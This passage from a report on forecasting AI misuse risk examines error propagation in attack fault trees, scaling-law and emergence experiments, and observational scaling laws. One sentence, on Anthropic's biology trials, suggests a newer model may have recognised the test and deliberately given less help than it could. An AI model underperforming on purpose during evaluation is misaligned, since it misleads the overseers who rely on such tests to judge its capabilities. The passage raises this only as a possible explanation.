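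Absolute errors are more limited than relative ones. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) shows that a chain of probabilities cannot amplify an error in one of them, because the error at the end is the original error multiplied by a factor for each link, and no factor exceeds one. If an expert's figure for one step is 10 points too high, the chance of the attack will be at most 10 points too high. A wrong capability score changes every step at once, so the final error can exceed the error in any single step, though not by much. At its steepest, the probability of a single step in the example rises 3.8 points for each 0.1 of score, while that of the five-step attack rises 5.0. Even with an unlimited number of steps, the attack's steepest rate would not exceed about one and a half times that of a single step.

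The kind of instability that matters depends on how the analyst will use the number. A hospital that only wants to know whether a particular attack will probably succeed can ignore the difference between a chance of one in four million and one in 5,000. But expected damage is proportional to the chance of success, so a 42-fold change in P changes expected damage 42-fold. If criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, raising θ from −2 to −1 raises the expected number of successes from about one every 40 years to about 20 a year.

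### Shared errors also raise the average

When a forecaster is unsure of the score, entering each step's average probability into the tree does not give the average risk. Suppose θ is equally likely to be −0.5 or +0.5, so each of five required steps succeeds 50% of the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives 3.1%. But the steps are all hard together or all easy together, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.34% in the first case and 14% in the second, so the correct average is 7.4%. In an OR gate with five alternative routes, using the averages overstates the risk, giving 97% instead of the correct 93%.

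*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that a fault tree with independent basic events excludes confounding, the influence of a hidden common cause. The capability score is such a cause. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when they use one set of failure records for several identical pumps, because an error in the records affects every pump's estimate. In its 2017 guidance on uncertainty, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation and requires analysts to include it in the calculation or show that it is negligible.

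The effect of ignoring this correlation is often negligible in nuclear plants. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that ignoring it underestimates both the average risk and the uncertainty, but that earlier studies of whole plants found very small differences. A plant's total risk comes from many unrelated causes, and few of them share data. An AI risk model has the opposite structure, since the same attacker uses the same model at almost every step. Earthquakes are a better comparison, because they shake all of a plant's equipment at once. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) developed a separate method for analysing which pieces of equipment tend to fail together in an earthquake.

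Engineers don't all agree that the correction is an improvement. Hunt (2000) argues that treating components as correlated merely because their failure rates come from the same data is too pessimistic, and that assuming no correlation is more realistic. For example, one pump may be better made than another even if both failure rates come from the same records. This objection is weaker for an AI model, because the same model writes both the phishing email and the malware. It still has some force because one score can't capture all of a model's skills, so the right average would lie somewhere between 3.1% and 7.4%.

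The correction is easy to make in a Monte Carlo simulation. Murray and colleagues describe giving events with a shared cause a common parent, a variable that the computer draws first and that affects all of them. If the parent is θ, each run draws one capability score, reads every step's probability off its curve at that score, and then evaluates the tree. If each run drew a separate score for each step, high and low errors would cancel, and the result would look far more certain than it is.

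### Errors in the slope and the threshold

The forecaster also has to estimate the task-success curve. The logit of the success rate is a(θ − b), so placing one step's threshold b too high by 0.3 has the same effect at that step as placing the score θ too low by 0.3, but the error in θ affects all five steps. If the errors in the five thresholds are independent, they partly cancel, and their combined effect on ln P grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. They won't cancel if the benchmark makes all the tasks look harder than they are, as Ho and colleagues suspect for the newest ones.

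An error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the forecast is from the tested models. Suppose tests of models near θ = −2 have established that each step succeeds 4.7% of the time, but the results fit any slope between 1 and 2. The three curves below agree at −2 and then separate.

| Slope a | Implied threshold b | Each step at θ = −1.5 | Each step at θ = 0 | All five at θ = 0 |
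|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.0 | 7.6% | 27% | 0.14% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 9.5% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 2.0 | −0.5 | 12% | 73% | 21% |

The slope hardly changes the chance of a single step half a unit beyond the data. But it changes the chance of the whole attack by a factor of about 150 at two units beyond, even though the forecaster predicts the future model's score exactly.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows the danger of extrapolating beyond the data. An O-ring, one of the seals in the booster rockets, failed in unusually cold weather. *5.1 Case study*, a chapter of an online statistics text, lists the 23 earlier flights. The coldest was at 11.7°C, and Challenger took off at −0.6°C. At the edge of the data, the fitted sigmoid puts the chance of at least one O-ring problem at 94%, according to *5.4 Prediction*. At the launch temperature, *4.6 Prediction* gives 99.96%,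 with a 95% interval from 48% to almost 100%. The best estimate was more extreme beyond the data, although the evidence for it was weaker. If each of an attack's five steps had this interval, the attack's chance of success could be anywhere from 3% to near certainty.

The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers discussed the cold using a chart that left out flights with no O-ring problems, because they thought those flights carried no information. Without them, the chart did not show the effect of temperature. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by dropping models that failed every attempt at a task, since those failures help locate the bottom of the curve.

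### Steep curves and two-case forecasts

The slope also determines how much warning a forecaster gets. A step's success rate climbs from 10% to 90% as the capability score rises by about 4.4/a. With a = 1.5, that is 2.9 units, or about five years at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. With a = 20, it is 0.22 units, or less than five months. The next section covers whether real curves are that steep.

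If all five steps of the example have a slope of 20 and the score is again −0.5 or +0.5 with equal chance, the attack essentially never succeeds at −0.5 and succeeds more than 99.9% of the time at +0.5. The average is 50%, which is far from the probability at either score. Averaging also hides how steeply the probability rises with the score. If the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, raising the central forecast by 0.1 moves the average by no more than about 8 percentage points, so the average changes gradually even though the real probability jumps.

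When a model's forecast capability is near a threshold, the forecaster should therefore report the probability of harm if the model falls short, the probability if it passes, and the estimated chance that it passes. Readers who need the average probability of harm, for example to calculate an insurer's expected losses, can work it out from these numbers, but they couldn't recover the numbers from the average alone. The average is a poor basis for choosing safeguards, because protections suited to a 50% risk may be unnecessary if the model falls short and inadequate if it passes.

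Nuclear practice supports this. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about which of several models is right. Analysts usually represent the first with a probability distribution. They could handle the second by weighting the models and combining them, but the NRC says this is not typical and asks them to check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, gives an example in its 2008 guidance. An analyst assumes that a component in a harsh environment has a 50% chance of failing. If the 50% has no clear basis, the analyst should also calculate the result with the component certain to fail. A 50% capability forecast should be treated the same way if it only means that we don't know which side of the threshold the AI model will be on.

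The forecaster doesn't have to present every imaginable jump in capability. The regulatory guidance that EPRI quotes calls only for reasonable alternatives, meaning those with some precedent and a physical basis. For an AI forecast, a precedent might be an earlier model that suddenly became very good at a similar task.

### Fixed steps, bottlenecks and spread-out thresholds

The five-step example makes a forecast look as sensitive to error as possible, because every step depends equally on the model. Steps that don't depend on the model lower P without increasing its relative sensitivity to the forecast error. If two of the five steps had a fixed 50% chance, the error of 0.5 either way would give P a range from 0.8% to 7.8%, a factor of 9.5 instead of 42.

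A fixed step can also act as a bottleneck. If one step succeeds 5% of the time whatever model the attacker has, the whole attack can't succeed more than 5% of the time, however much the other four steps improve. Anterola and colleagues find this pattern in biological attacks, where AI helps most with information, while the physical work and hands-on skill still limit the chance of success.

Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on the cap. First, a stage that looks like one hard step may be an OR gate. Three independent ways through, each with a 5% chance of success, give a 14% chance overall, nearly triple the original limit. Second, AI may turn a physical obstacle into an informational one, for example through automated laboratories, and the supposedly fixed step would then have its own task-success curve. They therefore treat the bottleneck as a temporary assumption that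 someone has to keep checking.

Spreading out the thresholds lowers P but leaves it sensitive to forecast errors. If the five thresholds are at −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 instead of all at zero, P at θ = 0 falls from 3.1% to 0.34%, but it still rises by a factor of 42 between θ = −0.5 and θ = +0.5. The maximum rate at which P rises with θ is only about 14% lower. An AND gate requires every step to succeed, so when the hardest step becomes easy, the whole attack does too. The spread does give analysts some warning, because they will see the easier steps become routine first.

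Spreading out the thresholds helps more when the forecast is a total over separate harms. If five unrelated attacks would each do the same damage, and each has a different one of the five thresholds, expected damage rises in stages as models pass them. In the middle of that rise, it grows about half as fast as it would if the attacks shared a threshold. A government adding up the risk from many kinds of crime can therefore expect a steadier forecast than a hospital worried about one kind.

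Finally, the curves may not be sigmoids. The success rate for a step may level off below 100% because some targets are well defended. If each of five steps levels off at 80%, the attack can succeed no more than 33% of the time. Performance may also fall from one model to the next. Anterola and colleagues report that people preparing a biological protocol in Anthropic's trials did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it, but that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so this may be noise, or the newer model may have recognized the test and given less help than it could.

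For any other smooth curve, the relative sensitivity of an AND gate is still the sum of the steps' relative sensitivities, but each step's sensitivity is no longer a(1 − p). A true jump has no slope to measure. If a new model raises the probability of one step from 5% to 90%, the probability of the whole attack rises 18-fold, and a sensitivity calculated from earlier models would not have predicted that increase.

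## Training experiments: smooth gains and sudden ones

Some researchers train a series of models with the same recipe, changing only model size and the amount of training text. They then fit a curve to the smaller models' results and check whether it predicts the largest model's. These experiments provide the most controlled evidence on the first two links of the chain, from training inputs to capability and from capability to success on tasks. The curves can predict loss on general text very accurately, and they predict success on a task fairly well once the smaller models sometimes succeed at it. Until the smaller models do, the usual methods have little evidence to work from, and a forecaster worried about a new kind of harm is usually in that position.

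### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of this kind while it was training GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company recorded its predictions before training ended. They concerned HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short functions in the programming language Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work, and OpenAI fitted this formula to it:

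−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI estimated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Suppose the left side is 4 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 1.8%. If k is 0.1, a thousand times more compute halves the left side to 2, and the typical pass rate rises to about 14%.

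OpenAI split the problems into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But OpenAI had set aside the 15 hardest problems. The method only works if every model in the fit solves every problem at least once, because the logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined. The forecast therefore left out the problems that GPT-4 might have been the first to solve.

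The same report describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Many later forecasts go through the loss. The first stage uses the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but applies it to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers instead of the loss on general text. The second stage converts that loss, L, into accuracy with a sigmoid:

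accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the accuracy of a model that only guesses, a + b is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between those two accuracies. The constant k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. This is a task-success curve with loss in place of the capability score.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this method with a "ladder" of 16 small models. They trained four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four amounts of text each. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions for both target models were within 2 percentage points of their actual scores. The average error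 across all eight was about 4 points.

The largest errors were on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the predictions were about 17% below the true scores. Bhagia and colleagues found they could spot such cases in advance, because forecasts for the large model tended to be poor on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated a lot near the end of its training. The correlation between this fluctuation and the forecast error was 0.82.

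Both stages of Bhagia and colleagues' method added error. On average, their predictions of the loss on a benchmark's answers were off by 5% to 7%, and their predictions of accuracy from the true loss were off by about 4%. Forecasts of a model's overall training loss can be much more accurate. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a research team called Marin registered a forecast in advance for the final loss of the largest model in Delphi, its series of openly published models. The forecast used runs with 300 times less compute and was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

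*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, argues that forecasters would do better to predict accuracy directly from compute, without predicting loss first. The group used a formula much like OpenAI's, after subtracting what a model would score by guessing. Their average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method on the same models. They think the two-stage method does worse because the second stage amplifies errors from the first. On ARC-Challenge, the two-stage curve fit the small models more closely than one of the direct curves but predicted the large models less accurately, so a good fit to past models is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

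Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy in a single step, and their errors exceeded 30 points. The two groups worked on quite different problems, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Bhagia and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter target had about 200 times the compute of the largest model in their ladder, while Krajewski and colleagues' targets had at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest model they fitted. Krajewski and colleagues also discarded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they say the formula becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

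Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how far such a curve can be reliably extrapolated. They ran a backtest, fitting a method to earlier or lower-compute models and scoring its predictions for later or higher-compute ones. They used the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tasks from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. They first fitted only the models trained with the least compute, then added models with more compute step by step, each time predicting the performance of the model with the most. The predictions became reliable once the fit included a model with about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated across a compute gap ten times as large, but on problems chosen because small models could already solve them.

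The number of attempts also changed the forecast. With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve levelled off at a pass rate of about 14%, however much compute went into training, but with a hundred attempts it did not level off. A forecaster who assumes that a criminal will ask a model only once may therefore predict a limit that does not apply to a criminal who asks many times.

### The dispute over emergence

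*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) brought the term "emergence" into this debate. It defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and it collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones scored far above it. Forecasters can't predict such an ability by extrapolating from the small models' scores, because those scores show no trend.

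In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a benchmark counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. The table shows four successive models whose accuracy per token improves steadily.

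| Accuracy per token | 5-token answer correct | 20-token answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A researcher who gives credit for each correct token sees gradual progress from 80% to 99%, while one who requires a perfect 20-token answer sees the models go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding three models later. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 50 such questions, the first model has a better than even chance of scoring zero, even though it has some ability.

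GPT-4's results on the American bar exam show how much the choice of scale matters. OpenAI reported that the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored around the 10th percentile of test takers and GPT-4 around the 90th. In marks, the score rose from 213 to 298 out of 400. Most human candidates score within a narrow band, so a moderate gain in marks moved the model past most of them.

### When the harm is all or nothing

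The scoring argument is a good reason to doubt that anything sudden happens inside the model, but it is much less reassuring about harm. Malware with one wrong command in twenty may not run at all, and an intruder who gets past four of five defences has stolen nothing, so the strict score is the right one for harms like these. When an attack needs every step to succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, just as the chance of getting a long answer right is the product of the chances of getting each token right. The risk can therefore jump even though every underlying skill improves smoothly.

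The argument does help forecasters predict the jump, because they can measure accuracy per token, extend that smoother trend and calculate when complete answers will start to succeed. However, small errors in the trend become large errors in the predicted success rate. For a script of 200 tokens, an accuracy of 95% per token gives a success rate of 0.0035%, while 96% gives 0.028%, eight times as high.

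The calculation also assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer and that errors are independent. Neither assumption holds for a model that can run its program, read the error message and try again. Such a model may succeed much earlier than pⁿ implies.

Partial credit can be informative in itself when a person finishes the model's work. If a model writes most of a working program and a skilled criminal repairs the rest, the quality of the unfinished program is a fair measure of how much the model helped. An amateur who cannot repair it gets no working program until the model can write the whole thing. The same improvement could therefore raise the risk from experts gradually and the risk from novices suddenly, so a fault tree should use a different curve for each.

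### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

A smoother score does not always make a benchmark predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The model gives each option a probability, and the tester counts the most probable option as its answer. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

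Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability therefore wouldn't be enough to predict the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues followed this effect through each step of the scoring. They first took the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer out of all possible text. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation between this value and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability on the listed options and rescaled it to add up to one, the share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to 40%. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened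 the correlation further.

These shifts among wrong options don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another doesn't affect the answer if both are far behind the correct option, but changes it if one of them overtakes the correct option. The Brier score, a continuous measure, was little easier to predict, because it also depends on how the model distributes probability over the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 reply, which has the same first author as this study, because replacing an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one can hide a jump without making the result easier to predict.

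One remedy would be to forecast the probability of each wrong option separately. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities usually rise with the probability of the correct option as compute grows, perhaps because a better model recognizes plausible answers. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. For risk forecasts, it is simpler to choose tasks in which the model has to produce something that works, because an attacker has to do that too, rather than pick from four options.

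### Loss thresholds

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) gave the strongest evidence that some jumps are more than a product of scoring. It compared models by loss instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and only then did performance begin to rise, even with continuous scores.

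A loss threshold would be very useful to a forecaster, because loss is the quantity that scaling laws predict best. If an ability appears at a loss of 2.0 and the next model should reach 1.9, the forecaster can expect that model to have the ability. But nobody knows where the threshold is until someone has trained a model past it. If no model has shown an ability yet, the forecaster knows only that its threshold is below the lowest loss reached so far.

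Thresholds are also hard to carry over from one developer to another, because each may measure loss on its own data, and the relation between loss and ability depends on the text used. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite several studies in which two models with the same loss had about the same abilities, whatever their size. But they also compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a set of questions about conversations. Models trained on one collection seemed to improve faster when the researchers measured loss on C4, while models trained on the other seemed to improve faster when the researchers measured loss on computer code.

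### Chance in training

Training also depends on a random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the training data. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models on artificial tasks, varying only the seed. On some tasks, models of the same size either mastered the task or failed, with few in between. Making the models larger mainly raised the share that succeeded. Someone who trained a single model of each size would see a sudden jump at whichever size happened to succeed first, even though the chance of success had risen smoothly.

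A leading developer usually trains its largest model once, so it gets one draw from this distribution. Suppose 30% of runs at the planned size would learn a skill and then succeed 90% of the time, while the rest would succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate of about 31% describes neither kind of model, so this forecast too should give the two cases separately.

It is harder to say how often this happens in large models. Small models trained on artificial tasks differ greatly from a commercial system trained on trillions of words, in which a skill may develop in many ways. Few people could check, because training a leading model ten times to see how much the results vary would cost ten times as much as training it once.

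### How steep the curves are

In the fault-tree calculations, a slope of 1.5 gave about five years' warning as a step went from 10% to 90% success, while a slope of 20 gave less than five months. The Delphi models give a rough idea of which slope is more realistic. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Delphi model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, while the largest, trained with 10²³, scored 25.9%.

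If the success rate was about 2% at 10²² operations and followed a sigmoid from there, raising it from 10% to 90% would take about 35 times more compute. A developer that quadruples its training compute every year would need roughly two and a half years, which is equivalent to a slope of about 3 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. Better algorithms would shorten the time. A transition this fast could surprise someone who looks only at the smaller models, but it is much slower than it would be with a slope of 20.

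This estimate is for the average over a whole benchmark, which changes more smoothly than results on individual problems. Even if each problem had a sharp threshold, the average would rise gradually as long as the thresholds were spread out. OpenAI noticed in 2023 that results on individual HumanEval problems sometimes got worse with scale even though the average followed the formula. A basic event in a fault tree is more like a single problem than a benchmark average, so an analyst who takes the slope from a benchmark will probably underestimate how sharp the step is.

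### How often scaling is regular

Lourie and colleagues (2025) also made the broadest count of how many tasks scale predictably. They plotted performance against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier experiment, whose authors had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly along the expected line. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then improved suddenly.

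They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had tested in slightly different ways. The trends clearly differed on three of them. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's results rose and fell, while the other's followed a clean curve. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models covered too small a range of losses, while the other group saw one over a wider range.

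The 39% of tasks that Lourie and colleagues counted as regular were those whose accuracy was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A breakthrough that followed a perfect sigmoid counted as irregular, although a forecaster who knew the sigmoid could have predicted it. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and many of the tasks may have been too hard for most of them. Krajewski and colleagues found good fits on all twelve of their benchmarks, but they chose well-known ones, held the ratio of text to parameters fixed, and ignored models near chance. The two studies suggest that performance on most tasks is predictable once models score clearly above chance. Neither study estimates how many tasks will reach that point with the next model.

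Some of the irregularity may come from careless training of the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. They tried to fit a scaling law for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, using the best result from several combinations of settings at each size. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations per size. It was clearly visible with 64, but accurate only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. About 8% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

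This helps forecasters, because tuning a tiny model takes little compute. It also means an apparent jump between a small model and a large one may only show that the small one was badly tuned. But Lourie and colleagues studied loss, not success on tasks, and even for loss they warn that extrapolation compounds small errors. They recommend using small experiments more to learn which design works better at scale than to predict exact numbers.

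### Looking for a signal before the first success

Since the ordinary methods fail when small models score zero, several groups have looked for a way to measure ability below that point.

The most direct way to measure a rare success is to give the model more attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will score zero on a normal test, but in 100,000 attempts it will succeed about ten times, which is enough to estimate the rate. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced a version of this method called PassUntil, in which the model attempts each problem until it succeeds. The researchers used results from a series of smaller models to predict how well a model of modest size, with 2.4 billion parameters, would write code before they trained it. The prediction deviated from the actual result by only 0.05%.

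Cost limits how far below the threshold this method can measure success rates, because each tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as many attempts. The attempts are affordable when the task is to write a short program that a computer can check. But van Adrichem and colleagues calculate that one attempt by a leading model at a long simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000. Measuring a success rate of one in a thousand would therefore cost several million dollars for each model in the series.

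Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training, called fine-tuning, on examples of the task itself. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller size than ordinary ones, and the more examples they see, the smaller that size is. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to few or no examples to estimate the size at which ordinary models would start to succeed. In the best cases, they correctly predicted success for models with up to four times the compute. That range is short compared with OpenAI's factor of 1,000, but Snell and colleagues were predicting abilities that their models did not yet have.

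In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues reported a method for forecasting further ahead. They give the model hints that make a benchmark easier by degrees. They can show it the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token the weaker one writes. With half of the words visible, Delphi models solved more than 7% of the GSM8K problems even with a thousandth of the compute at which unaided success begins.

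A hint turned out to work much like extra compute. Leaving aside a floor and a ceiling, the success rate follows a single formula:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

Here C is the logarithm of the training compute and H is the amount of help. Because both terms are part of the same sum, more help lowers the capability threshold without changing the shape of the curve. Researchers can so estimate the constants from small models given hints, then set H to zero and C to the logarithm of the planned compute to predict how a large model will perform without hints.

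Researchers used the third kind of hint to predict the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with a tenth of the target's compute only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and harder tests, including AIME, an American mathematics competition, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method could also overestimate scores. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the largest would score nearly 100% on AIME, but that model scored 12%.

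Chance in training affected this method too. The Delphi team had trained most of its smaller models only once. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies with different seeds and averaged them, which gave a mean error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 for the original single runs. A forecaster who cannot afford repeated runs of the large model can still afford them for the small ones, and they seem worth the money.

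The method has not yet been tested on the cases that matter most for risk. In the main comparison, hints beat the ordinary method in 17 of 19 tests, but van Adrichem and colleagues left out benchmarks on which every model in a family still scored zero. The tests therefore don't show how often hints would predict a success that doesn't happen, a false alarm that could lead a developer to delay a release.

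Testers also need a correct solution before they can reveal parts of it as hints. For a simulated attack, they could replay the first part of a successful break-in and let the model finish it, as van Adrichem and colleagues suggest, though they have not tried this on dangerous tasks. If no human or model has ever completed the attack, testers have nothing to replay. The forecaster would have to go back to judging the separate steps, and the fault tree may not include the steps of a new kind of attack.

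### When the recipe changes

All these methods assume that the large model is a bigger version of the small ones. This assumption matters, as Krajewski and colleagues showed when they trained a second series of models only on C4, a collection of web text. These models improved along the usual curve on general questions but scored no better than chance on code and mathematics, while models trained on a mixture that included both subjects improved steadily. If a developer trained several generations on web text and then added code, the new model would succeed at tasks the old curve predicted it would fail. Performance would jump sharply between two successive models, because of a decision the developer already knew about.

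Reinforcement learning is the most important change in how models are trained today. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from learning to predict text and that later reinforcement learning had no significant effect on them. Developers now devote far more compute to reinforcement learning and use it to teach skills such as programming and mathematics. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formulas to models before any such training, and they warn that it can change accuracy enough to require different formulas.

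Forecasts of reinforcement learning cover smaller increases in compute. The curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted held up when they doubled the compute, whereas researchers have forecast the earlier stage of training across increases of 100 or 1,000 times. Van Adrichem and colleagues included finished models that had been through the later stage, and their forecasts for these were also better than the standard ones. But the developers had released those models as products, not as a controlled series, so part of the error may come from differences in how they trained each size.

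Outsiders can rarely repeat these experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues chose Pythia in 2025 because they knew of no other public family with enough models, a wide enough range of compute, and a known amount of training text for each model. Of the five families that van Adrichem and colleagues used a year later, only Delphi was a true ladder. A company can train a ladder for its next model for about 1% of that model's cost, but regulators and independent researchers usually have only the finished models that different companies choose to release.

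## Observational scaling laws: fitting across existing models

An observational scaling law is a curve fitted to models that other people have already released, so a forecaster who can't train a series of models of different sizes can still fit one. Thousands of released models are available, compared with the handful of sizes in a typical family. But they differ in their training text, design and post-training, so the forecaster needs a way to put them on a common scale.

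These fits predict a model's performance on one task well from its performance on others. Researchers have tested them much less on models more capable than any in the data, the case that matters for risk.

### From benchmark scores to a new task

Training compute is a poor common scale. Microsoft's Phi-2 took about a quarter of the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, from Meta, yet it scored 58% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the Llama model scored 44%. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore measure each model by its benchmark scores. They use compute only within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Their method has four steps:

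1. Collect the scores of many models on standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families, and eight benchmarks that cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other skills.
2. Compress the scores with principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Each sum is called a component. The first explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together about 97%.
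3. Within each family, fit a straight line from the logarithm of training compute to each component.
4. Fit a sigmoid from the three components to the success rate on the target task, using all the families together.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

S = r × log C + s
p = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

C is the training compute, S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three components, and p is its success rate on the task. The constants r and s differ between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The constants in the second formula are the same for all families. The first component is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming.

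To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's components into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. One of their tasks asks the model to unscramble the letters of a word. The fitted curve is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.00 × log₁₀(C) − 6.11

where C counts units of 10²¹ operations. The smallest Llama 2 model took 84 units. The logarithm of 84 is 1.92, so the right side is −2.26 and the predicted success rate is about 9%. The largest took 840 units, which adds 2.00 to the right side and gives just over 43%. Another tenfold increase would give 85%.

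The number in front of the logarithm is the slope. With a slope of 2.00, going from 10% to 90% success takes about 160 times more compute, or more than three and a half years for a developer that quadruples its compute every year. The fitted slope for three-digit subtraction is 5.50, so the same increase takes only about six times more compute, or 16 months. Both curves are smooth, but a forecaster who checked once a year could easily miss most of the second increase.

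### Tests on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues tried the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had described as emergent. For word unscrambling and a set of questions in Persian, they fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² operations) and predicted the other 30. On two arithmetic tasks, that cut-off would have included many models with nearly perfect scores, so they lowered it to a quarter of that value. They also left out GSM8K for these tasks, because a benchmark of arithmetic problems would have made the prediction too easy.

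In all four cases the components predicted the stronger models much better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues think that some apparent jumps come from having too few models. If only five models cover several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve can rise entirely in the gap between two of them.

The weaker models had already begun to succeed, though. At the cut-offs, the fitted curves give a Llama 2-style model about a 9% success rate on unscrambling and 16% on subtraction. On the Persian questions, where few of the weaker models did better than guessing, the forecast had a wider confidence interval. When the task was writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the prediction did not match the shape of the rise, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill. So this method, like most ladder experiments, has trouble forecasting performance on a task from models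 that have not yet begun to succeed at it.

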